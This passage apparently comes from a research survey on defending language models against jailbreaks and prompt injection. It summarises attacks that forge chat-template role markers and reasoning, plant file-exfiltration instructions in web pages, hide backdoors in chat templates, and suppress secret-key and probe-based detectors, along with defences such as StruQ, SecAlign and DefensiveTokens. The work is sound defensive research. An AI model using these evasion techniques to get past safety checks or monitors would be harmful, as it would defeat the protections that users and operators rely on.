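Models trained to reason at length before answering often don't show a refusal in their first token. Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *First Token Matters*, sampled replies to harmful requests from two such models, versions of Llama-8B and Qwen-7B trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. Most replies began with words such as "Okay" or "Alright", even when the model eventually refused. In one measurement on the last layer, "Okay" had a probability of 0.55 and "Alright" 0.45, leaving almost none for "I".

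This undermines D-STT, because counting the first tokens of such a model's refusals would select "Okay", which also begins its harmful answers. A check that looks for refusal words at the first position would find almost none. Kainan and Zychlinski work around this by inserting an empty reasoning section and reading the token after it. Their classifier was then 99.8% accurate on two reasoning models. But the labels came from the type of request, so the test doesn't show whether the models would have refused after reasoning.

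Yang and colleagues also looked inside the models. They derived a refusal direction v for each layer from an ordinary chat model of the same family, and averaged how far the state of token t points that way over all L layers:

S(t) = (1/L) × Σ h(t, l)·v(l)

The reasoning models' scores partly tracked those of their chat counterparts as they processed a harmful request, then dropped sharply at the first token of the reply. The gap between the two kinds of model widened by an average of 189% of the typical score for the Llama-8B pair, but only 20% for the Qwen-7B pair. The Llama reasoning model's score also dropped on harmless requests, so the drop alone would be a poor sign that a request is harmful.

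Forcing the single word "Safety" at the start of the reasoning reduced harmful replies on StrongREJECT from 37.4% to 4.5% on the Llama version and from 49.2% to 20.1% on the Qwen version. An eight-token sentence about safety was less effective on both.

The team's remedy, SafeToken, replaces the word with a learned vector. It adds a new token at the end of the prompt, and training on 1,000 examples adjusts only that token's initial vector, which has 4,096 numbers in the Llama version. The table gives the share of harmful replies before and after adding SafeToken. The last column gives the error rate on XSTest, which Yang and colleagues use to measure needless refusals.

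| Model | StrongREJECT | AdvBench | GCG | WildJailbreak | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1 Llama-8B | 37.3% → 2.2% | 35.0% → 0.6% | 62.0% → 25.3% | 50.8% → 23.2% | 5.2% → 11.6% |
| R1 Qwen-7B | 49.2% → 4.8% | 50.3% → 2.5% | 64.5% → 16.0% | 52.7% → 24.9% | 13.2% → 37.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.8% → 0.0% | 1.2% → 0.0% | 43.5% → 8.3% | 39.8% → 16.4% | 1.6% → 11.2% |

The token's position matters. When the team trained a token for the beginning of the prompt instead, both R1 models gave more harmful replies than with no token.

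SafeToken works far better on plain requests than on jailbreaks. According to Yang and colleagues, this is because the token helps a model act on a danger it has already detected, while a jailbreak can interfere with detection. An attacker can therefore suppress the token's effect without knowing its vector. Spoofing the token would only cause more refusals, though someone who could plant it in a web page might use it to make an agent stop working.

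### What a prefill leaves intact

In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (July 2026) examined the gap between recognizing harm and refusing when the attacker controls the start of the reply. On four open models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters, a short affirmative prefill cut the refusal rate for harmful requests from 63–100% to at most 5%. The harmful requests that the models now answered had average scores of 0.91 to 0.98 on a linear probe of the last prompt token, compared with 0.12 or less for harmless requests.

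A prefill cannot change a score read at that position. Kwon's experiment also shows that the models answered requests they had recognized as harmful.

To find where refusal fails, Kwon added the harm direction back to the hidden states of the reply. On Qwen2.5-1.5B, which has 28 layers, adding it at layer 12 restored the refusal rate to 48%, compared with 14% for random directions of the same size. At layer 8, the rates were 33% and 16%. In another test at layer 12, changing only the first half of a 22-token stretch, which included the prefill, worked as well as changing all of it (42% and 41%). Changing only the second half gave 6%, even at double strength, and changing only the onset gave 9%.

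A stronger intervention added the average difference between the model's states when refusing and when complying. Applied over the first half of the reply, it restored refusals to 74% at layer 12 of Qwen2.5-1.5B and 69% at layer 16 of Phi-3-mini, compared with 0% and 2% for random changes. Applied only at the start of the reply, it restored them to 13% and 4%. These low rates cast doubt on whether one forced token could make a model refuse after a prefill, although one token had a large effect in Yang and colleagues' work without a prefill.

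Kwon then prevented the early reply from attending to the prefill. Refusals rose only from 3% to 24%, but the same change to a base model with no safety training cut harmful content from 64% to 25%. The prefill seems to work mainly because models ordinarily tend to continue a text, not because it switches off a dedicated safety mechanism.

This favours reading the harm signal at the end of the prompt rather than at the first token of the reply, where the state depends heavily on whatever text the attacker has put in. The prefill lowered that state's projection on the harm direction from 2.80 to 0.22, and an innocuous forced opening on the same harmful requests lowered it further, to −0.82.

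A probe at the end of the prompt is still exposed to jailbreaks in the user's message, and Kwon's probe also depends on familiar wording. Its average score was 0.97 on AdvBench requests but only 0.49 on the unsafe questions in XSTest. Adding a second source of harmful training requests raised the XSTest score to 0.89, but it also raised the false alarm rate on XSTest's harmless questions from 12% to 64%.

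## Forged role markers and the defences against them

The attacks in earlier sections changed how the model responded to the prompt's role markers without altering the markers themselves. An attacker can also forge a marker, so that part of a user's message or a web page looks like a new turn in the conversation. A forged marker may mislead the model, but the operator's software still adds the genuine assistant header after the attacker's text. Nearly all the research measures whether the model is misled, and very little examines the genuine header.

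### A format that only the model has to follow

Training teaches a chat model to expect every conversation in one format, but users don't have to follow it. *ChatBug* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2024; published at the AI conference AAAI in 2025) studies two ways to exploit this. In a format mismatch, the attacker leaves out the template's tokens or uses another model's template. In a message overflow, the attacker's text continues past the assistant header and begins a compliant answer in the space for the model's reply.

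The test covered eight models and the 520 harmful requests in AdvBench. The table shows how often Meta's Llama Guard 2 classified the replies as harmful. For the last column, a model without safety training wrote the start of a reply tailored to each request.

| Model | Plain request | No template tokens | Overflow, same opening each time | Overflow, tailored openings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 3.7% | 40.4% | 89.4% | 95.2% |
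| Mistral-7B | 22.9% | 55.6% | 83.8% | 90.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.0% | 12.7% | 36.4% | 31.3% |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.0% | 50.0% | 84.2% | 94.1% |
| GPT-3.5 | 6.3% | 76.9% | 51.0% | 66.0% |
| Gemini Pro | 2.1% | Not possible | 83.5% | 91.0% |
| Claude 2.1 | 0.0% | Not possible | 8.5% | 80.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.0% | Not possible | 24.2% | 48.1% |

Leaving out the template also made an ordinary jailbreak more effective. GPTFuzzer, which automatically varies existing jailbreak prompts, succeeded against Llama-2 7.3% of the time with the template and 83.3% without it.

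Models gave harmful replies much less often with the wrong template than with none. With OpenAI's template, Llama-3 gave harmful replies to only 0.2% of requests, although Vicuna did so for 37.9%. Most of these models seem to need some recognisable sign that the assistant's turn has begun, but not necessarily the one from their training. This fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that models refuse less often when the header is missing.

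Someone who can write only the user message can't omit the header or carry out a message overflow. Omitting the header leaves a header probe with nothing to read, but an operator can prevent this with software that always adds the header. A message overflow is equivalent to a prefill, so it doesn't change a probe's score at the genuine header.

### The cost of training against it

Jiang and colleagues tested three defences on Vicuna. Self-Reminder adds reminders to behave responsibly before and after the user's message. SafeDecoding makes unsafe words less likely as the model writes. Adversarial training fine-tunes the model to refuse examples of both attacks. MT-Bench measures helpfulness on a scale of 1 to 10.

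| Countermeasure | No template tokens | OpenAI's template | Overflow, same opening | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.4% | 37.9% | 89.4% | 6.28 |
| Self-Reminder | 16.3% | 2.7% | 63.3% | 6.07 |
| SafeDecoding | 55.0% | 5.0% | 90.0% | 5.93 |
| Adversarial training, 5 passes through the data | 2.6% | 33.3% | 23.1% | 6.15 |
| Adversarial training, 20 passes | 0.0% | 0.0% | 1.9% | 6.02 |

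The team describes the fall from 6.28 to 6.02 as significant, roughly the difference between the largest and smallest Llama-2 chat models. But the other two countermeasures caused similar falls and gave far less protection.

The effect on the model's score also depends on the training method. When the team mixed in ordinary instructions, one version scored 6.36, higher than the original model, and let through 17.3% of the overflow attacks. A version trained for longer scored 5.26 and let through 50.6%. These results are also static, and the training and test attacks were of the same kinds, with requests from the same collection.

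### One reserved token or several ordinary ones

*Tensor Trust* (Toyer, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) reports an earlier case of forged markers. Players of an online prompt-injection game found that the characters of OpenAI's end-of-message marker had strange effects on GPT-3.5 Turbo.

The simplest defence is in the tokenizer, the software that splits text into tokens. If it always splits a marker in a user's text into ordinary tokens, as in Willison's Phi-3-mini example, typing the marker does not produce the reserved token.

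Willison was passing on a warning from the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, who compared the problem to SQL injection, in which a database runs a user's text as a command. Hugging Face's widely used library added the splitting option in August 2023, but programmers have to turn it on. Willison expected the library's chat-template function to handle the problem automatically, but in August 2024 he still wanted confirmation.

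If software joins the markers and the user's words into one string before splitting it into tokens, the tokenizer can't distinguish a genuine marker from a typed one. Operators can check their own version by putting the marker's characters in a test message and counting the reserved tokens the tokenizer produces. They should repeat the test after every update.

Some operators delete the reserved tokens from user input, but *MetaBreak* (Zhu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) showed that this isn't enough to stop attacks based on them.

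### Judging the speaker by style

Splitting a forged marker into ordinary tokens helps only if the model gives more weight to genuine markers than to text that resembles them. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* tested this with role probes, linear probes that estimate which role the model assigns to each token. The researchers put identical passages of web text inside different role markers, so the probes could learn only the effect of the markers.

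When text written in the style of a user appeared inside tool-output markers in real conversations, the probes still gave a 76% to 88% probability that it was the user's, depending on the model.

The probes' readings also predicted which attacks would work. The researchers hid one fixed instruction, to send out a private file, in web pages that an agent had to summarise, using 212 different framings. Some framings imitated other models' chat headers, while others stated in plain words that the text came from the user. Across 1,000 attempts, the agent followed the instruction 2% of the time when the probe scored it as least like user text, and 70% when the probe scored it as most like user text. Framings that named the user as the source made up 24% of the total but all of the top 5% by probe score.

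A second attack imitated the model's private reasoning. It worked on an average of 60% of harmful requests across six OpenAI models that had previously refused nearly all of them. When another model rewrote the forged reasoning in a neutral style but kept the argument, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

Text like this contains no reserved tokens, so splitting or deleting them would have no effect. A defence therefore has to change how the model treats untrusted text.

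### Reserved delimiters and training to ignore data

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) combines a filter with training. It puts the operator's instruction and the untrusted data in separate sections, and marks the start of each section and of the reply with reserved tokens. The filter removes those markers from the data, and repeats until none are left, in case a deletion creates a new one.

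The training data teach the model to follow only the instruction section. Half the examples are ordinary. In the other half, any data section contains an extra instruction, sometimes after a forged reply and forged markers. The correct answer always ignores the extra instruction. The table shows how often attacks made two models obey an instruction hidden in the data.

| Attack | Llama-7B, undefended | Llama-7B, StruQ | Mistral-7B, undefended | Mistral-7B, StruQ |
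|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extra instruction alone | 6% | 0% | 5% | 0% |
| Exact copies of the markers | 96% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| Near copies, best of nine kinds | 96% | 1% | 96% | 1% |
| TAP | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
| GCG | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

StruQ almost completely stops forged markers, including near copies that its developers designed to get past its filter, with little loss of answer quality. In a standard comparison, Llama's score barely changed and Mistral's fell from 80.0% to 78.7%.

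GCG still succeeds more than half the time without forging anything. The genuine reply marker is in place, but the model answers the wrong instruction after it, so preventing forgery doesn't ensure that the model answers the right one.

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, kept the separate sections but changed the training. StruQ makes the right answer more likely, but does nothing directly to make the wrong one less likely. SecAlign shows the model both answers and minimises

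L = −log σ(β log[π(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₁ | x)] − β log[π(y₂ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x)])

Here x is a prompt with a planted instruction, y₁ is the answer to the operator's instruction, and y₂ is the answer to the planted one. The model gives each answer probability π₀ before this training and π during it. The function σ is the sigmoid, and the constant β is 0.1. The loss L falls when y₁ becomes more likely or y₂ becomes less likely.

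On Llama-3-8B, the strongest attack in the SecAlign tests succeeded 97% of the time with no defence, 45% with StruQ and 8% with SecAlign. On Mistral-7B, the figures were 89%, 27% and 1%. The attackers had the weights of the defended models but used general methods.

Later attacks have done much better. *May I have your Attention?* (2025) acknowledges that SecAlign resisted nearly all GCG injections, but presents attacks, tailored to the model's architecture, that break defences based on fine-tuning. An improved version of SecAlign also did badly in a comparison published in October 2026.

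### Trust labels outside the text

That comparison comes from *Heads of Security* (Shilov, Yang and colleagues, 2026), whose defence gives each token a label that isn't part of the text. The operator's software labels the user's request "trusted", a tool's output "untrusted" and the chat template's own tokens "template". A forged marker in a web page is labelled "untrusted" like the rest of the page, whatever characters it contains.

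The labels control attention. Each attention head normally gives token j a weight proportional to exp(sⱼ), where sⱼ is a relevance score. With the defence, the weight becomes

aⱼ = σ(gⱼ) exp(sⱼ) / Σₖ σ(gₖ) exp(sₖ)

The gate σ(gⱼ) is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the labels of token j and the token attending to it. Suppose that without the gates, a head would split its attention equally between a user's request and a planted instruction. With a gate of 1 for the request and 0.1 for the planted instruction, the request gets 1/1.1, or 91%, and the planted instruction gets 9%.

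Training adjusts only the gates. Llama-3.3-70B has 46,080 of them, while SecAlign trains 349 million parameters on the same model. The team used SecAlign's training method and data, so the comparison mostly isolates the effect of the gates.

In the black-box test, a language model learned by trial and error to write injections that a particular target would follow. The table gives the highest success rate of any attacker against each version.

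| Model | Undefended | SecAlign | Attention gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99% | 82% | 1% |

Part of the gates' advantage may come from how the attackers learn, because an attacker that almost never succeeds gets little feedback. On GPT-OSS-20B, the attacker trained against the gates succeeded in only about 3% of its training attempts, and it later did worse against the gates than an attacker trained against SecAlign.

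The white-box attack did not have this problem, because it used the model's weights to measure how close each attempt came to succeeding. The team also had an AI model refine the attack against the gates over 50 rounds. The attack reached a 50% success rate on both sets of agent tasks, but needed about three times as much computation as against SecAlign or the undefended model. On one set, it took 6 × 10¹⁶ operations against the gates and about 2.2 × 10¹⁶ against the others. A modern data-centre chip can do roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second at its peak, so both amounts come to minutes of work, and the difference would hardly hinder an attacker who has the weights.

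The gates preserve accuracy on school maths problems but reduce performance on agent tasks. With one worked example in the maths prompt, the gated Llama-3.3-70B scored 93.2%, close to the original model's 93.7%. With SecAlign, accuracy fell to 2.0%, often because the model answered the example instead of the question. On the AgentDyn agent tasks, the gates cut the completion rate from 33.7% to 18.3%.

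Other designs also encode each token's role outside the text. One adds a learned role vector to each token's initial vector, and another, ASIDE, rotates the initial vectors of untrusted tokens. In Shilov and colleagues' tests, ASIDE made GPT-OSS-20B almost unable to use tools.

When asked to summarise emails and report any planted instructions, the original GPT-OSS-20B reported 11.0% of the instructions and the gated model only 3.1%. Most gates reduce attention to untrusted text, but a minority increase it, and with only those switched on, the model reported 28.2%. A gated model might therefore leave less evidence of an injection in the assistant header for a probe to find, although nobody has measured this.

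All these defences are for prompt injection, where the operator knows which text to distrust. In a jailbreak, the harmful request and the text that disguises it come from the same user and would normally get the same label.

### Who may write the template

Whether an attacker can write template tokens or start the assistant's reply (a "prefill") depends on the service as well as the model. According to Jiang and colleagues, OpenAI's own service let customers do neither in 2024. Microsoft's Azure service let them write the whole prompt for GPT-3.5, including the template, so the team could run both attacks on that model. Anthropic allowed prefills but not changes to the template, and it now rejects prefills for Claude Fable 5.1.

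A service that bans prefills may still let customers invent earlier assistant turns if it accepts a conversation as a list of messages. The software puts genuine markers around the invented turns, so splitting or deleting typed markers has no effect on them. An operator that needs to trust the conversation history has to store it itself instead of accepting the customer's version.

The template may also come from an attacker. Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, point out that a template is a small program, often bundled with the model's weights in a single file. Volunteers commonly repackage open-weight models this way, and one of them could alter the template to add hidden instructions whenever a chosen phrase appears in a conversation. The weights stay the same, and the model behaves as before until someone uses the phrase.

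Across 18 models, average accuracy on factual questions fell from 90% to 15% when the phrase was present and barely changed otherwise. On AgentDojo, a set of agent tasks, the altered templates made two of three models carry out the attacker's task in 61% and 69% of cases. The third did so in 19%, partly because it often ran out of space while reasoning. AgentDojo's own defence against prompt injection made no measurable difference, because it filters tool outputs and the hidden instructions came from the template.

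Hugging Face's security scans found nothing wrong with the altered files. The team informed Hugging Face and LM Studio, which makes software for running models, but neither had committed to a fix by publication.

An operator can compare a downloaded template with the model maker's original. The comparison also flags legitimate changes, which are common, but the operator only has to review the differences once. A whole platform may even be able to check its templates this way. Fogel and colleagues counted 3,130 distinct templates in the 1.8 million files of this type on Hugging Face, few enough for people to read. Automatic scanners would take less work, but an attacker who expects one can disguise the added code.

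For a token-based check, an altered template is more serious than any forged marker, because the template produces the trigger token. An attacker who controls the template could leave the token out, or put text before it that changes its hidden state. Fogel and colleagues did not test this, but Lin and colleagues showed that a single stray space after the header can have a large effect.

The operator can also use the same position for defence. Fogel and colleagues wrote safety instructions into the template and tested one model from each family on jailbreaks collected from the internet. Together with a safety-oriented system prompt, the template raised the refusal rate by an average of 12.5%, and no model refused any of the harmless questions. This evidence is limited because the harmless questions were simple factual ones that even a cautious model would have little reason to refuse, and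 the jailbreaks were not designed to get around the template.

### What the genuine header registers after a forgery

None of these studies measured a probe's score at the genuine header with and without a forged marker earlier in the prompt. The role probes in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* read the attacker's own text, as do the adapted versions that *Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) uses to detect injections. The available evidence is indirect and mixed.

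A forged marker can change the header's hidden state because the header comes later and causal attention lets it draw on earlier tokens. In the StruQ tests, undefended models followed the forged turn 96% of the time, even though the software put the genuine reply marker after the attacker's text. The first word of a reply depends on the final hidden state at that marker, so the forgery must have changed that state. A probe's score might not change in the same way, since it is a single weighted sum of the hidden state, often taken at an earlier layer.

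Other results suggest that the genuine header partly counteracts forged role markers. Zhu and colleagues found that the template text that hosted services add around a user's message disrupts forged turns, and that ChatBug's attacks did worse on those services than expected. They designed their own attack to overcome this, and it jailbroke models about as often as leading methods based on wording alone.

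A forged assistant turn puts a compliant answer before a genuine header. Zhang and colleagues designed Any-Depth Alignment for another purpose, but their prefill tests are a close comparison because they used the same order. When the header was inserted after 500 tokens of a harmful answer, Gemma-2-9B usually refused and the probe flagged nearly every case.

That is encouraging for header checks, but a forged turn may contain only a few agreeable words, which are much weaker evidence of harm than 500 tokens of harmful text. The forged text would also be inside the user's turn, where an attacker could adjust it to lower the probe's score.

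Anyone with an open-weight model could easily run a direct test. The test would take harmful requests that the model answers and record the probe's score at the genuine header for three versions of each: the plain request, the request with a forged marker as ordinary characters, and the request with the marker as a reserved token. It would also need harmless requests with the same forgeries as a control, because ordinary users rarely type role markers and a probe could learn to treat the markers themselves as a sign of attack. Such a probe would catch crude forgeries but would also flag a programmer who asks how chat templates work.

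## Secret keys and specially trained tokens

Anyone can look up an assistant header, so an obvious way to strengthen a token-based check is to build it on a secret. An operator could also train a token specifically for the check instead of using one from the chat template. Secrecy makes a check very hard to forge, but an attacker may be able to suppress the check without knowing the secret.

### A detector that has to repeat a key

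*DataSentinel* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2025) describes a prompt-injection detector built around a secret key. Before an application passes a web page or other outside text to its main model, a second language model, the detector, is told to repeat a random seven-character key and ignore the text that follows. If the key is missing from the output, the software flags the text, on the assumption that an instruction in it diverted the detector from its task. In one of the paper's examples, the detector repeats the key when given a clean film review, but answers "negative" when an attacker adds a request to judge the sentiment of a second review.

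Earlier detectors of this kind, called known-answer detectors, use an ordinary model. The better that model is at resisting planted instructions, the worse it is as a detector, because it repeats the key and misses the attack. Liu and colleagues therefore fine-tuned their detector to be more easily distracted. The training is called minimax because a simulated attacker tries to maximise what the defender tries to minimise:

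1. The simulated attacker searches for text that makes the main model carry out a planted task while the detector still repeats the key.
2. Fine-tuning updates the detector so that it stops repeating the key after those texts but keeps repeating it after clean ones.
3. The two steps alternate, for three rounds by default.

In the second step, training minimises

L = −(average ℓ over attacked texts) + β × (average ℓ over clean texts)

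where ℓ = −log P(key | the detector's prompt) and the constant β is 1. Suppose the detector repeats the key with probability 0.9 after a clean text and 0.8 after an attacked one. L is then about −0.12. If training lowers the second probability to 0.01, L falls to about −4.5.

The team tested the detector on seven language tasks, such as spam detection and summarisation, with 35,700 texts from nine existing attacks. The detector flagged at most 1% of clean texts on any task and missed at most 7% of attacks. An ordinary known-answer detector flagged up to 10% of clean texts and missed up to 21% of attacks.

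In the hardest adaptive test, the attacker knew both models' weights and the wording of the detector's instruction, but not the key, so the attacker practised on made-up keys. The planted task was always sentiment analysis. The table shows the share of attacks each detector missed.

| Main task | Ordinary known-answer detector | Fine-tuned without the simulated attacker | DataSentinel |
|---|---|---|---|
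| Duplicate sentences | 18% | 43% | 0% |
| Grammar correction | 29% | 31% | 3% |
| Hate detection | 34% | 24% | 6% |
| Logical inference | 27% | 16% | 0% |
| Spam detection | 53% | 28% | 1% |
| Summarisation | 39% | 27% | 4% |
| Sentiment analysis | 93% | 96% | 87% |

Training against a simulated attacker clearly helped, except when the main task was also sentiment analysis. In that case the attacker can change the wording until the main model misjudges the sentiment, without planting an instruction or adding anything that would distract the detector.

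The other results may be partly due to a weak attack. Its GCG search ran for 50 steps instead of the usual 500, according to Nasr and colleagues. Later adaptive attacks bypassed DataSentinel, and *How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (2025) attributes the weakness to the design of known-answer detection itself.

### What a repeated key proves

A repeated key shows that the detector did its test task, but the text may still contain instructions. The detector may ignore an instruction that the main model will follow, because the two models receive the text after different prompts. The detector may also follow the instruction and still repeat the key, since the rule only requires the key to appear somewhere in its output.

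Liu and colleagues demonstrated the first problem by using one model in both roles. The model was trained with StruQ, a defence that teaches a model to ignore instructions in its data section, and its main task was hate detection. Adaptive attacks passed the key test 99% of the time, and in 5% of those cases the model then carried out the planted task. With a SecAlign model, the figures were 95% and 4%.

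These shares are small, but in each case the same weights processed the same text twice, and the model ignored the instruction once and followed it once. The attacks also lowered task performance without reaching their goal. The StruQ model's score on hate detection fell from 0.65 to 0.45.

The key can be missing even when there is no attack. A chatbot user might paste in a document along with a legitimate instruction about how to handle it, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that DataSentinel could flag the input.

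### Guessing the key

Suppose an operator makes each key from three tokens, chosen at random from a vocabulary of 128,000. The number of possible keys is

128,000³ = 2,097,152,000,000,000

or about 2.1 quadrillion. An attacker who made a billion guesses, each against a fresh key, would have about a 1 in 2.1 million chance of ever being right. Even seven random capital letters, like the key in Liu and colleagues' experiments, allow about 8 billion combinations.

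A secret key protects well against spoofing, where an attacker tries to supply the right answer. It does little against suppression, because the attacker doesn't have to supply the key, as they would a password. The operator's software writes the key into the detector's prompt, so the attacker only needs a text that doesn't stop the detector from copying it. If a text works for 87% of keys, it passes 87% of the time, whether there are a thousand possible keys or 2.1 quadrillion.

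The same reasoning applies to a probe that reads a secret trigger token at the end of the prompt, since ordinary jailbreaks already lower the scores of header probes without using any knowledge of the probes. A secret token would prevent an attacker from computing the probe's exact scores, but an attacker with the model's weights could practise on other tokens, as Liu and colleagues' attacker did on made-up keys.

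### A secret prefix that restores refusals

Some companies let customers fine-tune a hosted model on their own examples, and a customer can use this to remove the model's refusals. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Fine-tuning based Jailbreak Attack with Backdoor Enhanced Safety Alignment*, propose that the model's provider defend against this with a backdoor, a technique borrowed from attackers. A backdoor is a hidden trigger that makes a model behave in a particular way, in this case safely, and a few training examples can be enough to create one.

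The provider adds 11 refusal examples to the customer's training data. Each has a secret prefix of 150 random tokens before the system prompt (the operator's standing instructions to the model). After fine-tuning, the provider puts the same prefix at the start of every request. The next table shows how often models that an attacker had fine-tuned on 100 harmful examples answered 275 harmful questions without a refusal phrase.

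| Model | Before the attack | No defence | 11 refusals, no prefix | 11 refusals with the prefix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 3.3% | 94.9% | 34.9% | 3.6% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5.5% | 75.6% | 60.0% | 14.9% |

The list of refusal phrases includes the bare word "illegal", so a harmful answer containing that word could be counted as a refusal. But GPT-4's ratings of the answers support the result. On a scale from 1 (harmless) to 5 (fully harmful), the defended Llama model averaged 1.22, compared with 1.11 before the attack.

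The protection comes from training the model to link the prefix with refusing. When Wang and colleagues left the prefix out of requests to the defended Llama model, its rate of harmful answers rose from 3.6% to 26.2%. Adding the prefix to a model trained on the 11 plain refusals barely helped (33.1%). Random tokens also worked better than a readable safety message of about the same length, which gave a harmful-answer rate of 7.3%.

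A customer who knew the prefix before fine-tuning could upload examples that break the link between the prefix and safe responses. An attacker would gain little by typing the prefix into a request, since the provider adds it anyway. Wang and colleagues chose random tokens partly to make the prefix hard to guess, and their tests assume it stays secret. If it leaked, the provider would have to fine-tune each model again with a new prefix, whereas DataSentinel can use a new key for every check.

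The harmful questions in these tests were also plain. The results show that the prefix survives hostile fine-tuning, but not whether it would withstand a jailbreak in the user's message.

### Trained tokens that the attacker may know

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Defending Against Prompt Injection With a Few DefensiveTokens*, assume instead that the attacker knows the tokens. They add five new tokens to a model's vocabulary and place them before the rest of the input. Training adjusts only the tokens' initial vectors, about 20,000 numbers in total, so a developer who doesn't need the protection can leave the tokens out and get the original model.

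The training data follow StruQ's method, except that the original model writes the correct answers, which helps preserve its style. Training took an hour on four data-centre chips.

The table shows how often planted instructions succeeded on 208 tasks. The last column is for models whose weights the team retrained with StruQ's method.

| Model | Hand-written attacks: undefended | With the tokens | GCG: undefended | With the tokens | StruQ retraining |
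|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 51.4% | 0.5% | 94.7% | 37.5% | 2.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.2% | 0.5% | 96.2% | 24.6% | 17.3% |
| Falcon3-7B | 84.6% | 4.8% | 94.2% | 59.4% | 48.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.3% | 1.0% | 95.7% | 73.6% | 46.2% |

The tokens had little effect on the quality of ordinary answers. Each model's win rate against GPT-4's answers changed by no more than 1.5 percentage points. On a set of agent tasks, the tokens cut attack success to below 3% on three of the models, but only from 23.5% to 15.8% on Qwen2.5.

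The GCG attacker used the tokens' exact vectors in its search, so the results already include whatever an attacker gains by learning them. On average, about half of these attacks succeeded.

Forging defensive tokens would be pointless, and it would also be difficult because no text a user types could produce a similar vector. On Llama-3.1-8B, the absolute values in a defensive token's vector add up to 4,332 on average, compared with an average of 34 and a maximum of 47 for ordinary tokens.

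### The start of the prompt or the end

Chen and colleagues also trained tokens for the end of the input, where most of the checks in earlier sections take their readings. On Llama-3.1-8B, a single token there stopped every hand-written attack but reduced the win rate from 29.1% to 10.7%. Five tokens reduced it to 5.1%. One token at the start of the input let through 0.5% of attacks and kept the win rate at 28.4%.

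In a model with causal attention, every later token can attend to the tokens at the start. Tokens at the start can therefore influence how the model processes the whole input, while tokens at the end affect little besides the reply. The team wrongly suggests that tokens at the start can attend to everything after them.

SafeToken, Yang and colleagues' learned token for reasoning models, worked at the end of the prompt but not at the beginning. But SafeToken is meant to make the model refuse, whereas DefensiveTokens are meant to keep it answering the right question.

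A token's position also determines whether an attacker can change its hidden states. Tokens at the very start, including Wang and colleagues' prefix, have the same hidden states for every request because nothing the attacker writes comes before them. An attacker may still be able to weaken their influence with text that draws attention away from them, as GCG suffixes do with a harmful request. Because these states never vary, a probe can't use them to tell one request from another. A token at the start can steer the model, but a check that has to judge the request must read from a later position, where the attacker's words can affect the result.

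Chen and colleagues state that DefensiveTokens are only for prompt injection and don't apply to jailbreaks.

### Rotating the check

If an attacker has prepared a text for one particular check, switching to another might catch it. For example, an operator could train several probes on different layers or tokens and pick one at random for each request.

But choosing a probe at random has a drawback if the attacker can try again. Suppose a text gets past three of five probes. It passes 60% of the time on the first try, and the chance that it passes at least once in three tries is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. If the system always used the same probe and that probe caught the text, retrying would never work. Running all five probes every time would also catch the text with little extra computation, but it would flag more harmless inputs, since any of the five could raise a false alarm.

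There is little experimental evidence on rotation. In *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers*, Leong (2026) studied "canaries", second classifiers whose scores an operator compares with the main classifier's. An attack on the main classifier often leaves the canary's score high, and the disagreement reveals the attack. Leong suggested choosing a canary that the attacker hasn't optimised against, but did not test rotating canaries.

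An exploratory experiment in the same paper rotated simple factual questions instead. In each of 1,950 sessions with three recent models, software used a secret key to choose a question and then checked the model's answer. An attacker without the key couldn't calculate which question would appear, but simple rules still recognised 38% to 60% of the questions because they were short and factual.

In another part of the experiment, planted instructions made the model give a vague reply instead of an answer. This worked in all 150 sessions with GPT-5.1 and 80 of 100 with Gemini 2.5 Pro, without setting off an alarm. The alarm required a score below 0.5, but the scoring gave 0.7 to any reply that was neither empty nor a refusal. Leong draws no conclusion from this about rotating classifiers.

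### Tokens trained to be read

Zhang and colleagues, who call header tokens "Safety Tokens", propose training dedicated tokens to gather evidence of harm. A later paper, *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (2026), uses "safety tokens" to mean ordinary vocabulary entries whose probabilities differ most between a safety-trained model and its base version, and tries to preserve the model's behaviour on them during fine-tuning. SafeToken is closer to the proposal, but it makes the model refuse rather than giving a probe new information.

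Adding a dedicated token only to a temporary copy of the conversation, as Any-Depth Alignment does with the header, could avoid the loss of quality that Chen and colleagues saw at the end of the input. Training could also include a simulated attacker, as DataSentinel's did, so that the token can be used to detect harm in text written to hide it. An attacker with the weights could still search for text that the training didn't cover, so a test of such a token would have to include that search and run it for more than 50 steps.

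## Detectors tested against attackers who target them

Most of the attacks in earlier sections were not designed around the safety check. Any-Depth Alignment's probe stopped nearly all of them, for example, but none used the probe's score. Attackers who take a defence into account succeed much more often. In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues bypassed most of 12 published defences, including DataSentinel. *What the Model Cannot See* (2026) also notes earlier research which found that attackers with access to a model's internals can evade detectors that read its activations.

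Detectors that read the last token of the prompt can also be weakened by attackers who target them. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, found that simple respellings, such as digits in place of letters, weakened detectors in early layers more than those in later ones. But a white-box attack reduced the share of attacks caught by a single-layer probe from 100% to 47.5%, at a threshold that flagged 5% of harmless prompts.

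### BASIS: two probes on the last token's attention

In *BASIS*, Qin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attacked their own prompt-injection detector. The detector uses the attention of the prompt's last token instead of that token's hidden state.

For each attention head, the software adds up the last token's attention to the operator's instruction, S_ins, and to the untrusted data, S_data. It leaves out the template's own tokens and computes

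ρ = S_ins / (S_ins + S_data + ε)

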